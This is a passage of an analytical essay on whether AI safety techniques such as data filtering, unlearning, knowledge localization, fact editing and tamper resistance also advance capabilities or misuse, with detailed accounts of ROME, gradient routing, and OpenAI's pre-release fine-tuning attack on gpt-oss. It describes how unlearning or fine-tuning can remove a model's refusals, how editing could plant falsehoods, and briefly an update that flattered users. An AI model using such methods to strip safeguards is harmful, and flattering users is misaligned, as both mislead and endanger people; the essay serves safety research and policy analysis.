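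Researchers who filter for quality are least likely to develop their own definitions of hazards, such as Anthropic's written rules about weapons or the expert labels that O'Brien and colleagues used. A company building a coding assistant has no use for these. They would mainly help someone who wanted to reverse the filter and collect dangerous virology, which is more a misuse risk than a contribution to general capabilities. Researchers have to apply for access to WMDP's collection of biology papers for a similar reason.

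## Does finding where knowledge is stored also help people edit and insert it?

Knowledge localization means finding, or deciding in advance, which parts of a model hold particular knowledge. It could let a developer remove that knowledge with less damage to the rest of the model than unlearning usually causes. But someone who knows where a model stores a fact might also be able to change that fact or add a new one. Capabilities researchers would welcome that, since facts change and retraining a large model is expensive.

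### Tracing a fact through a model

Causal tracing, the best-known way to locate a fact in a model, comes from research on editing. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to study how GPT models recall facts, such as that the Space Needle tower is in Seattle.

Causal tracing runs the model three times. In the first run, researchers give the model the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle", and record its internal state at every layer and token. In the second run, they add random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", which usually ruins the prediction. In the third run, they keep the noise but restore one of the recorded states. If the model predicts "Seattle" again, that state probably carried the information.

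effect of a state = probability of "Seattle" with noise and the state restored − probability with noise alone

Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of that effect came from the layers' feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately.

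To test whether these blocks really store facts, the researchers developed an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats a weight matrix *W* in one block as a memory. When the model reads "Space Needle", earlier calculations produce a list of numbers *k*, the key. Multiplying *W* by *k* gives another list, the value, which carries information about the tower. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME searches for a value *v* that makes the model answer "Paris" without otherwise changing what it takes the Space Needle to be. It then updates the matrix:

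new *W* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*) × *u*ᵀ

The list *u* controls which subjects the edit affects. For another subject with key *q*, the value changes by (*v* − *Wk*) × (*u* · *q*). ROME sets *u* so that *u* · *k* is exactly 1 and *u* · *q* is small for most other keys, which it estimates from Wikipedia text. If *u* · *q* is 0.1 for another Seattle landmark, that landmark's value changes a tenth as much as the Space Needle's.

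On a standard set of 10,000 facts, ROME made the model give the new answer 99.8% of the time. Fine-tuning one layer did nearly as well, at 99.6%. On rephrased questions, ROME scored 88.1% and fine-tuning 82.1%. A later method, MEMIT, can edit many facts at once and spreads each change over several layers.

### Deleting a fact is a kind of editing

ROME's update could also delete a fact, because its formula doesn't require the new value to represent a real city. A developer could choose a value that leaves the model with no information about where the Space Needle is.

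Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, treat replacing, erasing and strengthening a fact as versions of one problem. For a prompt asking where the Autonomous University of Madrid is, the versions differ only in their target:

| Goal | Change to the model's answer |
|---|---|
| Replace the fact | Make "Sweden" more likely |
| Erase the fact | Make "Spain" less likely |
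| Strengthen the fact | Make "Spain" more likely |

The loss functions can be almost identical too. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, used one loss for both jobs and changed a single term:

replacement term = −log(probability of the new answer)

removal term = −log(1 − probability of the old answer)

The other two terms, which protect the remaining facts and ordinary text, stayed the same. A better way to remove facts is therefore likely to be a better way to replace them. This doesn't show whether localization improves either removal or replacement.

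### Does it help to know where a fact is?

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and used ROME to replace each fact at nine layers. They measured how far each edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible increase. If tracing finds the best place to edit, edits should work better in layers where the tracing effect is strong.

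They found no such pattern. At ROME's usual layer, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Across four editing methods and several versions of the problem, including erasure, tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

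Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing often placed facts outside the layers that ROME normally edits, yet ROME scored above 96% at every layer they tested except the last. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, so an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. Someone who wants to change a model's answer can therefore skip the tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests methods for editing models' moral judgments, applied ROME at a default layer without causal tracing.

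This result suggests that research on locating knowledge contributes little to editing. But Hase and colleagues measured only whether the model's answer changed. A developer who wants to remove a fact needs a stricter test, because an edit that overrides the fact from another layer scores well on this measure even if the original fact remains in the weights. Suppression can likewise score as well as removal on WMDP.

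### Editing where the model looks facts up

Guo and colleagues applied such a test. They distinguish two stages in recalling a fact. When a model reads an athlete's name, some layers look up the athlete's sport and add it to the model's internal state. Later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Causal tracing measures effects on the final answer, so it tends to pick out the extraction stage. Changing that stage can block the answer while leaving the sport in the internal state.

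To find the lookup stage, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the model's internal state after each layer, and chose the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose quickly. They then trained three models with seven to nine billion parameters to associate 16 or 64 athletes with different sports, each time updating only the components chosen by one localization method.

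They tested the edits much as Deeb and Roger tested unlearning, by retraining each model on the correct sports of half the athletes and asking about the rest. Retraining restored as much as 63% of the lost accuracy when the edited components had been chosen using causal tracing, but only about 20% when they were the lookup layers. The classifiers could also still recover almost all of the original sports from the early layers of the models edited using causal tracing.

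Targeting the lookup layers also made the replacement more thorough. The researchers edited the models using one sentence format, then tested them with multiple-choice questions. Models edited in the lookup layers gave the new sport more than 40 percentage points more often than models edited anywhere else. This is fairly direct evidence of spillover through reuse of a method, because the same understanding made deletion harder to reverse and insertion work better.

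The relearning comparison covers only one task with three sports, though. On the other editing tasks, facts came back so easily or so rarely that the choice of components made no clear difference. The classifiers also need a short list of possible answers, so the researchers had to analyze a more varied set of facts by a different method, partly by hand. An athlete's sport is a single association, but knowing how to alter a virus involves many facts and the ability to combine them, so there may be no single lookup stage for it.

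Later work has made localization more precise without settling this problem. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call localization a useful starting point but warn that a model may store the same information in many places. They describe PISCES, a 2025 method that uses a sparse autoencoder to break the model's weights into features with recognizable meanings, such as biological toxins, and then reverses the features for the unwanted concept. They report that PISCES reduces accuracy on the concept to near chance and damages other knowledge less than earlier methods do. In principle, someone could strengthen a feature in the same way.

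Edits can also leave traces. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains that every row of ROME's change to a matrix is a multiple of the same list of numbers, a pattern that can reveal which layers someone edited. An attacker could look for similar patterns to find where a developer deleted something.

### Choosing the location before training

A developer can also decide in advance where a model will store hazardous knowledge, instead of searching for it after training. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) do this in *Gradient Routing* by controlling which weights each piece of text can change. They add extra neurons to a model, train it so that the labeled hazardous text mainly updates those neurons, and then delete them. A little more training on harmless text repairs some of the damage caused by the deletion.

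Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a model with 28 million parameters trained on children's stories. The forget set was stories that mention forests or trees. When every such story was labeled, filtering them out was the method most robust to retraining. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did. The likely reason is an effect the researchers call absorption. Once the extra neurons can predict the labeled forest stories, they also help predict the unlabeled ones, so the rest of the network has less to learn from those stories.

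They also tried it on a model with 700 million parameters. They routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "viruses" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting the neurons initially hurt predictions of ordinary web text even more than predictions of virology papers. After the repair step and retraining on two virology papers, the loss was higher than before deletion by 0.182 on virology papers and 0.032 on web text. Since the loss is −log *p*, the model gave the correct token about 17% less probability on average in virology papers and 3% less in web text. The method had partly separated the two subjects, but the model retained much of its knowledge of virology.

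*Beyond Data Filtering* introduces a stricter version, selective gradient masking. This method divides the weights into a deletable part and the rest, and treats text differently depending on its label.

| Training text | Deletable weights | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as hazardous | Learn | Do not change |
| Confidently labeled as harmless | Switched off | Learn |
| Unlabeled | Learn | Learn |

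The researchers used it to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The deletable part contained one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer, or about four million weights in total, less than 2% of the model. They compared masking to two filters, a weak one that removed articles on biology and a strict one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

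To make the losses easier to interpret, they calculated how much less computation an ordinary model would need to perform equally badly:

compute penalty = 1 − computation an ordinary model needs for the same loss / computation used for the full ordinary model

| Subject | Masking | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
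| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

Masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter and kept more knowledge of neighboring subjects than the strict filter did. The filters improved general knowledge because the researchers replaced the discarded articles with more training on other subjects. Masking made general knowledge slightly worse, so there is no sign here of spillover through the treated model.

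In the paper's headline result, restoring biology knowledge took seven times as much text after masking as after the unlearning method RMU. Masking had almost no advantage over filtering by this measure. Recovery took 92 million biology tokens with either masking or the strict filter, and 85 million with the weak filter.

Masking should be most useful when the labels are unreliable. In another experiment, the researchers tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, and deliberately left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. With a filter, the model would have learned from all 144 million. That percentage also shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. But these models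 are tiny, and Spanish is much easier to distinguish from English than dangerous virology is from ordinary biology.

### Could a company sell the removable part?

A developer can leave the deletable weights in place for some customers. One training run would then produce both a model for the public and a more knowledgeable one for approved laboratories. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites evidence that models learn less well from material added after pretraining, so keeping the weights might work better than teaching the restricted model biology later.

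With the settings that removed the most biology, the full model wasn't worth selling to biologists because its compute penalty for biology was 85% even before deletion. The researchers then enlarged the deletable part and let biology text update some of the shared weights. This reduced the penalty to 30% before deletion, but after deletion it was 88%, so the restricted model retained more biology knowledge than a filtered one. A company would have to choose between a better model for specialists and one with less biology knowledge for everyone else.

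The deletable weights also work only with the model they were trained with, so a company couldn't install them in a different model. Because there are so few of these weights, they would be easy to leak, and anyone who had them and the restricted model could restore the knowledge without further training.

Here too, capabilities researchers had similar ways to build models in parts before the safety method appeared. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some parts of the network process each token. Adapters are small sets of weights that a developer can add and train for a new task while leaving the original model unchanged. Cloud and colleagues describe a 2021 design, DEMix, that gives each subject its own expert in every layer. Disabling a subject's experts approximates a model that never trained on that subject.

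Gradient routing adds to these designs the ability to work with incomplete labels. In the experiment with children's stories, DEMix failed unless every forest story had a label. Gradient routing can also group related ideas from very few examples. Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to one number in a model's internal state, and related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with that number too. Increasing the number made the model write about California.

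The same paper shows how this could help train more capable agents. In a simple grid game, an agent had to reach diamonds and avoid ghosts, but the researchers could check only some of the squares it reached. With gradient routing and 5% oversight, the agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much oversight. Developers want to train agents with less feedback for commercial reasons as well as for safety. Results from a five-by-five grid are weak evidence that the method would help them, but training with less feedback seems a more plausible route to better models than deleting virology knowledge.

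### Filling the gap with false facts

Developers can also insert knowledge by training a model on synthetic documents, which another model writes. Tice and colleagues used such documents to make models choose aligned actions more often. O'Brien and colleagues tried to use them to protect a filtered model from later tampering. They reasoned that a model taught false virology might resist learning the truth better than one taught none. Anthropic's alignment team had already reported a successful small-scale demonstration of the idea.

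O'Brien and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite the 24,453 papers in the WMDP biology forget set in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice. The other changed the text radically and kept referring to high-school cell biology. They then mixed these documents into the final phase of training.

The false documents seemed to make the models slightly slower to learn hazardous biology during a fine-tuning attack, but O'Brien and colleagues found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. Training on the documents often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. The researchers suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better on the test. They also had Claude rewrite each paper separately, so the errors probably didn't add up to a consistent set of false beliefs.

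This failure doesn't suggest that developers would struggle to insert true knowledge. True papers on a subject mostly support one another and fit with the rest of the training data, while false ones conflict with the correct biology the model has learned elsewhere. A team that wanted to replace a model's knowledge of virology this way would need to invent a coherent alternative, and a model that had learned it might give dangerously wrong answers to legitimate researchers.

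### Do frontier developers need to edit facts?

Editing facts probably matters little for the most capable models, because developers have easier ways to supply information. To give a model this morning's news, a company can connect it to a search engine or put the article in its prompt. Even the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data could use an abstract in the prompt. Anyone can correct or withdraw such sources without changing the weights. To teach a model a whole subject, further training is more practical than writing thousands of facts into a matrix, and it also gives the model practice in using those facts together.

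The published research fits this view. The main experiments in *CounterMoral* (2026) used GPT-2 XL, which was released in 2019, and a smaller experiment used Llama 2. Barez and colleagues note that ordinary prompting often controls behavior better than intervening inside the model. Companies may edit their models privately, but these results give them little reason to.

Hase and colleagues warn that someone could misuse editing to put harmful beliefs or dangerous knowledge into a model. An attacker who already has the dangerous facts gains little from this, because they could put them in the prompt. Planting a falsehood in a model that other people will download is a more realistic misuse, and it would not improve the model's general capabilities.

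The main uncertainty is whether localization will extend from facts to skills. Hase and colleagues think a better understanding of models will probably improve editing eventually, and the work of Guo and colleagues gives this view some support. A method that could find and strengthen whatever a model uses to plan or to debug software would be far more valuable than one that makes a model say the Space Needle is in Paris. Safety researchers would want much the same method to remove a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack, because that ability also depends on planning and debugging.

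## Can knowledge-removal methods be turned against safety training?

A model learns to refuse harmful requests through training, much as it learns virology, so a method that can make it forget virology can probably make it stop refusing too. In *EvoMU*, Batorski and Swoboda (2026) use a language model to search for better unlearning losses. They warn that unlearning methods, including their own, could be "repurposed to remove safety behaviors".

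Their search shows why. Each candidate loss is a formula with four inputs:

unlearning loss = *f*(forget set now, retain set now, forget set originally, retain set originally)

Each input is a list of average log-probabilities, which measure how likely the current or original model is to give the answers in that set. The text is not an input. Suppose one forget set contains a fact about a virus, another contains a refusal, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the other inputs also match, the formula returns the same loss and penalizes both answers equally. People decide what is hazardous when they choose the forget set, and the formula includes no check on that choice.

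Pretraining data filtering is much harder to misuse in this way. Developers mostly teach models to refuse after pretraining, and an attacker can't filter data that a model has already been trained on.

Developers could also weaken refusals by accident while removing something else. Barez and colleagues list preserving a model's safety features during unlearning as an open problem.

### What does unlearning add to fine-tuning?

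People already fine-tune open-weight models to remove their refusals, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* puts the number of altered models in the thousands. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed, in a survey covering January 2024 to early March 2026.

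Unlearning doesn't seem to offer a large advantage over fine-tuning for removing a model's refusals. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) applied unlearning to refusals in one area. It worked about as well as fine-tuning and also weakened refusals in other areas.

Better unlearning methods could still help an attacker remove a model's refusals with less damage to its other abilities. A model that has only lost its refusals is more useful to the attacker than one that also reasons worse. Unlearning research also aims to make changes hard to reverse, but this would help an attacker less, because anyone who wants a version that refuses can download the original.

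Removing refusals gives a model no new knowledge or skill, so this misuse adds little to general capabilities and mainly reduces the safety benefit of unlearning research. Removing refusals could still have some commercial value. For example, a hospital might want an assistant that discusses drug overdoses frankly, and a precise way to remove unnecessary refusals would make that assistant more useful.

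### When the refusals are gone

A model can help with a weapon from memory only if it both complies with the request and has the knowledge. If these are roughly independent,

chance of harmful help = chance that the model complies × chance that it has the knowledge

The numbers below are made up. They are for a model that complies with 2% of harmful requests when its refusals work and 95% when someone has removed them.

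| Model | Chance it has the knowledge | Harmful help with refusals | Harmful help without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 1.6% | 76% |
| Filtered | 10% | 0.2% | 9.5% |

Filtering prevents 1.4 harmful answers per hundred requests when the model's refusals are intact, and 66.5 per hundred when they have been removed. A developer who tested only models with intact refusals might conclude that filtering has little benefit.

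The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained, for example, had no instruction tuning, the later training in which a model usually learns to refuse, so their low scores on hazardous biology reflected missing knowledge. Removing the refusals from a chat assistant built on such a model would not give it that knowledge. An attacker would still have to find the information and either train the model on it or put it in the prompt.

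Unlearning gives less protection here if it only suppresses the knowledge. The attacker then has two learned behaviors to undo, and further training can often undo both.

O'Brien and colleagues think a model's lack of dangerous knowledge could also help developers of closed models, who may have to make a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. They can't rely entirely on software that screens requests, because some attacks will probably get through. If the model also resists many kinds of tampering, that is strong evidence that it lacks the dangerous ability rather than just refusing to use it.

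However, filtering can't keep a model's refusals from being removed. O'Brien and colleagues tested versions of the model that Maini and colleagues had trained on only the safest text, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than versions trained on unfiltered text. For harms that need no special knowledge, such as writing abusive messages, little else prevents a model without refusals from complying.

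### Hazardous text as a by-product

Researchers have to collect hazardous text before they can remove knowledge of it from a model, and the same collection can help an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues used the papers in the WMDP biology forget set both to build their filter and to attack the filtered models.

This is why access to the papers is restricted. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that helped create the collection, asks researchers to list their name, affiliations and everyone they will share the papers with. Academics must also name the senior researcher they work under. All researchers agree not to pass the papers to anyone else without permission.

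The WMDP test questions, by contrast, are public. Li and colleagues had experts exclude the especially hazardous ones and took legal advice on US export controls. A test can still work without its most dangerous questions, but leaving the most dangerous papers out of a forget set is a bigger loss because they describe most directly the knowledge the model should lose.

A filter produces a similar collection in the form of the documents it rejects. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld the rejected documents as a precaution. Much of that text was already public, so the danger lies mainly in having it sorted. A simple measure of how much sorting a filter has done is

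concentration = share of hazardous documents caught / share of all documents removed

The strong filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. If it caught every hazardous document, the concentration of hazardous text is about 12 times as high in the removed documents as in the original data, though most of the removed text is still harmless. If a filter caught every hazardous document while removing only 0.94% of the total, the concentration would be about 106 times as high. Developers want more precise filters because they keep more of the harmless biology text, but greater precision also makes the removed documents more useful to an attacker.

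It is unclear how much an attacker would gain from such a collection. If good data is the main obstacle to an attack, as O'Brien and colleagues expect, a leaked collection might save the attacker a lot of work. But web pages that mention viruses may be much less useful than papers chosen by experts.

Secrecy also makes safety research harder. Outsiders who want to check a claim of tamper resistance need high-quality hazardous text to attack the model with. If only the developer has that text, outsiders may test with weaker material and overestimate how well the safeguard works.

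### Removing an algorithm to see whether a model can reinvent it

Unlearning also has a use that is explicitly about capabilities. A language model that produces a proof or an algorithm may have worked it out or remembered it from the training data. In *Unlearning as Ablation*, Yang (2025) proposed telling these apart by making a model unlearn a known result and then asking it to derive the result again.

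For this to work, the model has to lose more than the result's name and standard wording. Yang defines a "forget-closure" that also includes paraphrases, the intermediate steps toward the result, and indirect chains of reasoning that would reveal it. The model keeps only basic principles and permitted tools. A proof checker or a set of program tests then checks whether the model has succeeded.

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind with ten famous algorithms and three open-weight models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning to remove one algorithm at a time. The model answered questions about the algorithm, and a second model gave each answer a reward of 1 if it was readable, revealed nothing about the algorithm and did not use a garbled version of its name. Any other answer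 earned 0.

The treated model then had to write a program that solved the problem within time and memory limits that the original algorithm could meet. It could run code, and after a failed attempt it reviewed its own work and tried again. The researchers ran 128 trials at each of three hint levels. These are the success rates for the best model, a small version of Qwen3 trained to reason at length:

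| Algorithm | What it does | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray | Orders binary numbers so that neighbors differ in one digit | 70.3% | 60.9% | 100% |
| Euclid | Finds the greatest common divisor | 64.8% | 97.7% | 100% |
| Floyd–Warshall | Finds shortest paths between all pairs of points | 44.5% | 80.5% | 100% |
| Dijkstra | Finds shortest paths from one point | 22.7% | 83.6% | 98.4% |
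| Bellman–Ford | Does the same when some distances are negative | 15.6% | 64.8% | 92.2% |
| Moore vote | Finds the majority item in a list | 0% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Prim | Finds the cheapest network joining all points | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Manacher | Finds the longest palindrome in a text | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt | Finds a word in a text | 0% | 10.2% | 18.0% |
| Strassen | Multiplies matrices with fewer multiplications | 0% | 0% | 0% |

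The model reinvented five of the ten algorithms without a hint. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it did well when it could approach the answer by gradual improvement and badly when the algorithm required a counterintuitive step. After further training on the Strassen problem itself, with the step-by-step hint, the model wrote correct programs for 62.5% of the problem's variants.

These rates could be too high, because the model may have remembered some of what it seemed to reinvent. Its forgetting score averaged 99.8%, but a judge assigned that score by reading the model's reasoning and answers, which can't show whether knowledge was removed or only suppressed. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge may have remained. As a check, they trained another version to imitate the unlearned model, a step meant to keep hidden knowledge from carrying over. That version could solve the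 same set of problems.

The rates could also be too low. The 14-billion-parameter model succeeded with Euclid's algorithm in only 5.5% of trials, even when the prompt explained it step by step. Yet it solved 59.5% of the problems on a general programming test, down from 61.8% before unlearning, so it very likely could follow the explanation. Unlearning had rewarded it for never revealing the algorithm, so it may have avoided writing the algorithm even when the task required it.

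A better test of forgetting would help with the first problem. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) builds two forget sets that ask about the same scientific claims in different ways. Researchers make the model unlearn one set and test it on the other. If it can still answer, it has forgotten only a particular wording of the claims. Extra retain sets check that the model still knows the rest of the paper a claim comes from and the earlier work that paper cites.

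### Does this help capabilities research?

Yang argues that better unlearning allows stricter tests, which will help researchers to measure scientific discovery by AI and "eventually to achieve" it. This is the most direct link between unlearning and capabilities in the literature, because a better method of removing knowledge would immediately improve a tool for developing AI scientists.

The experiment has already shown that a model does better when its failed attempts are reviewed. With no hint, the best model averaged 9.5% across the ten algorithms without reviews, 21.8% when it reviewed its own failures, and 34.8% when a larger model that still knew the algorithms reviewed them. Without reviews, the model's attempts got shorter from round to round, and it sometimes gave up or blamed the testing software. Anyone building a research agent could use this finding, but Zhao and colleagues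 took the idea from existing AI research systems, so the spillover is probably small.

Developers can also test for discovery more simply, by giving a model problems that nobody solved until after its training data ends, or that nobody has solved at all. Zhao and colleagues note that systems built on language models have already found algorithms that beat the best human designs on selected tasks. Those algorithms are better evidence of invention than rediscovery after imperfect unlearning. Failures by models with 4 to 14 billion parameters are also weak evidence of the limits of much larger ones. Unlearning is still useful when researchers want to repeat a test on a problem whose answer and difficulty they already know.

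The same experiments could help safety researchers test whether removing knowledge does lasting good. Yang suggests that chemists could make a model unlearn a well-known way to synthesize a compound and see whether it finds the route again. A developer who had removed knowledge of a chemical weapon would want to run a similar test, but would count rediscovery as a failure of the safeguard. The results for algorithms may overstate the danger of rediscovery, since a model can test a program in seconds, while a proposed synthesis may take days of laboratory work to check.

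## Do claims of tamper resistance lead to wider release of capable models?

A safeguard can spread capabilities even if nobody reuses the method behind it, because a company that trusts the safeguard may publish a model it would otherwise have kept private. Anyone who downloads the model then gets all its abilities, including writing software and planning experiments, and the company cannot take them back.

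The made-up scores below show what such a release would change. The best existing open-weight model scores 60 for general ability and 30 for how much it would help someone build a weapon. The company's model scores 70 for general ability and, without a safeguard, 45 for help with a weapon. An attacker can choose any open model, so the last column gives the highest score available.

| What the company does | Best general ability anyone can download | Most help with a weapon anyone can download |
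|---|---|---|
| Keeps the model private | 60 | 30 |
| Publishes it without a safeguard | 70 | 45 |
| Publishes it with a safeguard that holds | 70 | 30 |
| Publishes it with a safeguard that attackers undo | 70 | 43 |

General ability rises by 10 points in all three releases, even if the safeguard works perfectly. But the safeguard is responsible for that rise only to the extent that it made release more likely:

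effect of the safeguard = chance of release with the safeguard − chance of release without it

### Who argues that safeguards make release acceptable?

Researchers who develop safeguards often present them as a way to make open release safer. A University of Oxford press release about the filtering experiments of O'Brien and colleagues, *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, quotes two of the researchers. Yarin Gal describes the challenge as building models "that we can distribute to all" without raising the risk of misuse. Stephen Casper says that filtering can help developers "balance safety and innovation in open-source AI". Both offer the method to people who want to publish models, though neither says that a filtered model is automatically safe to publish.

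Some policy proposals would make the release of a model depend on its safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate its risks. More capable models would face stricter conditions, and the weights of some might go only to verified users. Such a rule could prevent releases that happen today. It would also make safeguards more important, because a convincing claim of tamper resistance could move a model from restricted to open release.

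Safeguards could also replace government restrictions. The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* describes what the United States could do if it decided that open-weight models posed an unacceptable biological risk. Ideally, in the author's view, safeguards would become robust enough to make most of these measures unnecessary.

The most direct evidence that developers reason this way comes from the British government's AI Security Institute, which writes that developers of specialized biological models have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights. Maiwald and colleagues call filtering the safeguard of choice for these models. Their examples are the genome model Evo 2 and the protein model ESM3-open, whose developers left many viral sequences out of the training data. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* also says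 that developers rely on filtering to prevent misuse.

The justification a team gives for releasing a model may not be why they released it, though. Biologists commonly share their models, and a team that had always planned to publish might add a filter and mention it afterwards.

These safeguards are also fairly weak. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters adversaries rather than blocking them, and fine-tuning can reverse it cheaply if the missing sequences are public. Developers of biological models may therefore be citing a safeguard that doesn't hold. But the resulting spillover into general AI capabilities is probably small, because a model trained on proteins or genomes can't write software or plan a project. For general-purpose models, the best-documented case is gpt-oss.

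### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before releasing it

OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the company reused filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o, to remove harmful material from the training data, especially hazardous biology, and cut several biology datasets to about half their size. OpenAI also trained the models to refuse dangerous requests.

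The researchers then assumed that an attacker would try to undo all this. The assumed attacker had technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attack, the researchers fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model with OpenAI's best internal methods.

They first used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability. To make it as dangerous as possible in biology, they trained it to search the web and solve biology problems, including the WMDP questions on biology and chemistry. It had been weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they had another model insert errors into real procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking exercises.

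Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" level of capability. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. On OpenAI's biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, then one of the best open-weight models, with web access.

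The hacking exercises made little difference. Without hints, the model failed every test that required it to attack a simulated network from start to finish. Its mistakes mostly came from poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up too early, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this testing and concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either area. Wallace and colleagues write that their results "contributed to our decision to release the model".

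So OpenAI assumed that the refusals would fail and tried to find out how dangerous the model would then be, rather than relying on a claim of tamper resistance. The researchers fine-tuned only their own model, so they underestimated what attackers could do with its open competitors. But the test was still a better basis for a decision than the refusal rate of an unaltered model, which is very weak evidence of what people will do with the weights.

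### Did the filtering matter?

Filtering could still have helped gpt-oss pass this test, because a model that knows less biology should be less dangerous after fine-tuning. To check, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in the same way. After they removed the refusals from both, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini on the biology tests. They concluded that cutting the data had no substantial effect. This result led Casper and his co-authors to describe the filtering as ineffective in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

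That verdict applies to a fairly mild intervention. If ten documents explain the same technique and five are removed at random, the model can still learn it from the other five. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to remove every hazardous document they could find. The comparison also reveals little about the filters from GPT-4o, because the only difference in training data that Wallace and colleagues report between the two models is the reduced biology datasets.

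OpenAI could have tested those filters more directly by training gpt-oss on the documents they removed. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this might have made the model more dangerous than their fine-tuning did. OpenAI already had the documents, while an attacker would have to find similar text elsewhere.

Still, the evidence suggests that reducing the biology data didn't change the decision. If gpt-oss had scored about the same after training on all the data, it would probably have passed the same review.

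Copies spread quickly after OpenAI published the weights. *Open Technical Problems* reports more than three million downloads of the larger model a month from Hugging Face alone, though the number of users is probably much smaller because software often downloads the same model repeatedly. The paper contrasts the release of gpt-oss, which OpenAI can't undo, with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

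Other people soon removed the refusals too. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions without the refusals appeared. They also point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

### When a model would fail without a safeguard

Gpt-oss could pass its test without tamper resistance because it wasn't capable enough to be very dangerous. That may not be true of OpenAI's later models. In July 2025, weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues think even small open models may reach that level if progress continues at a similar pace. They write that developers will then probably need new approaches to keep releasing models safely, including methods that prevent users from fine-tuning a model for certain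 tasks. One of their examples is TAR, which trains a model against a simulated attacker.

Tamper resistance didn't lead to the release of gpt-oss, but OpenAI's own researchers foresee that it might allow the company to release a more dangerous successor.

Thinking Machines made a similar argument in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which explains why it published the weights of its two Inkling models. The company tested both models internally, had four outside organizations test Inkling, and ran a fine-tuning study to find the worst an attacker could do. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed. It did not claim to have a durable safeguard, and called the removal of dangerous capabilities "an active research question rather than an established solution".

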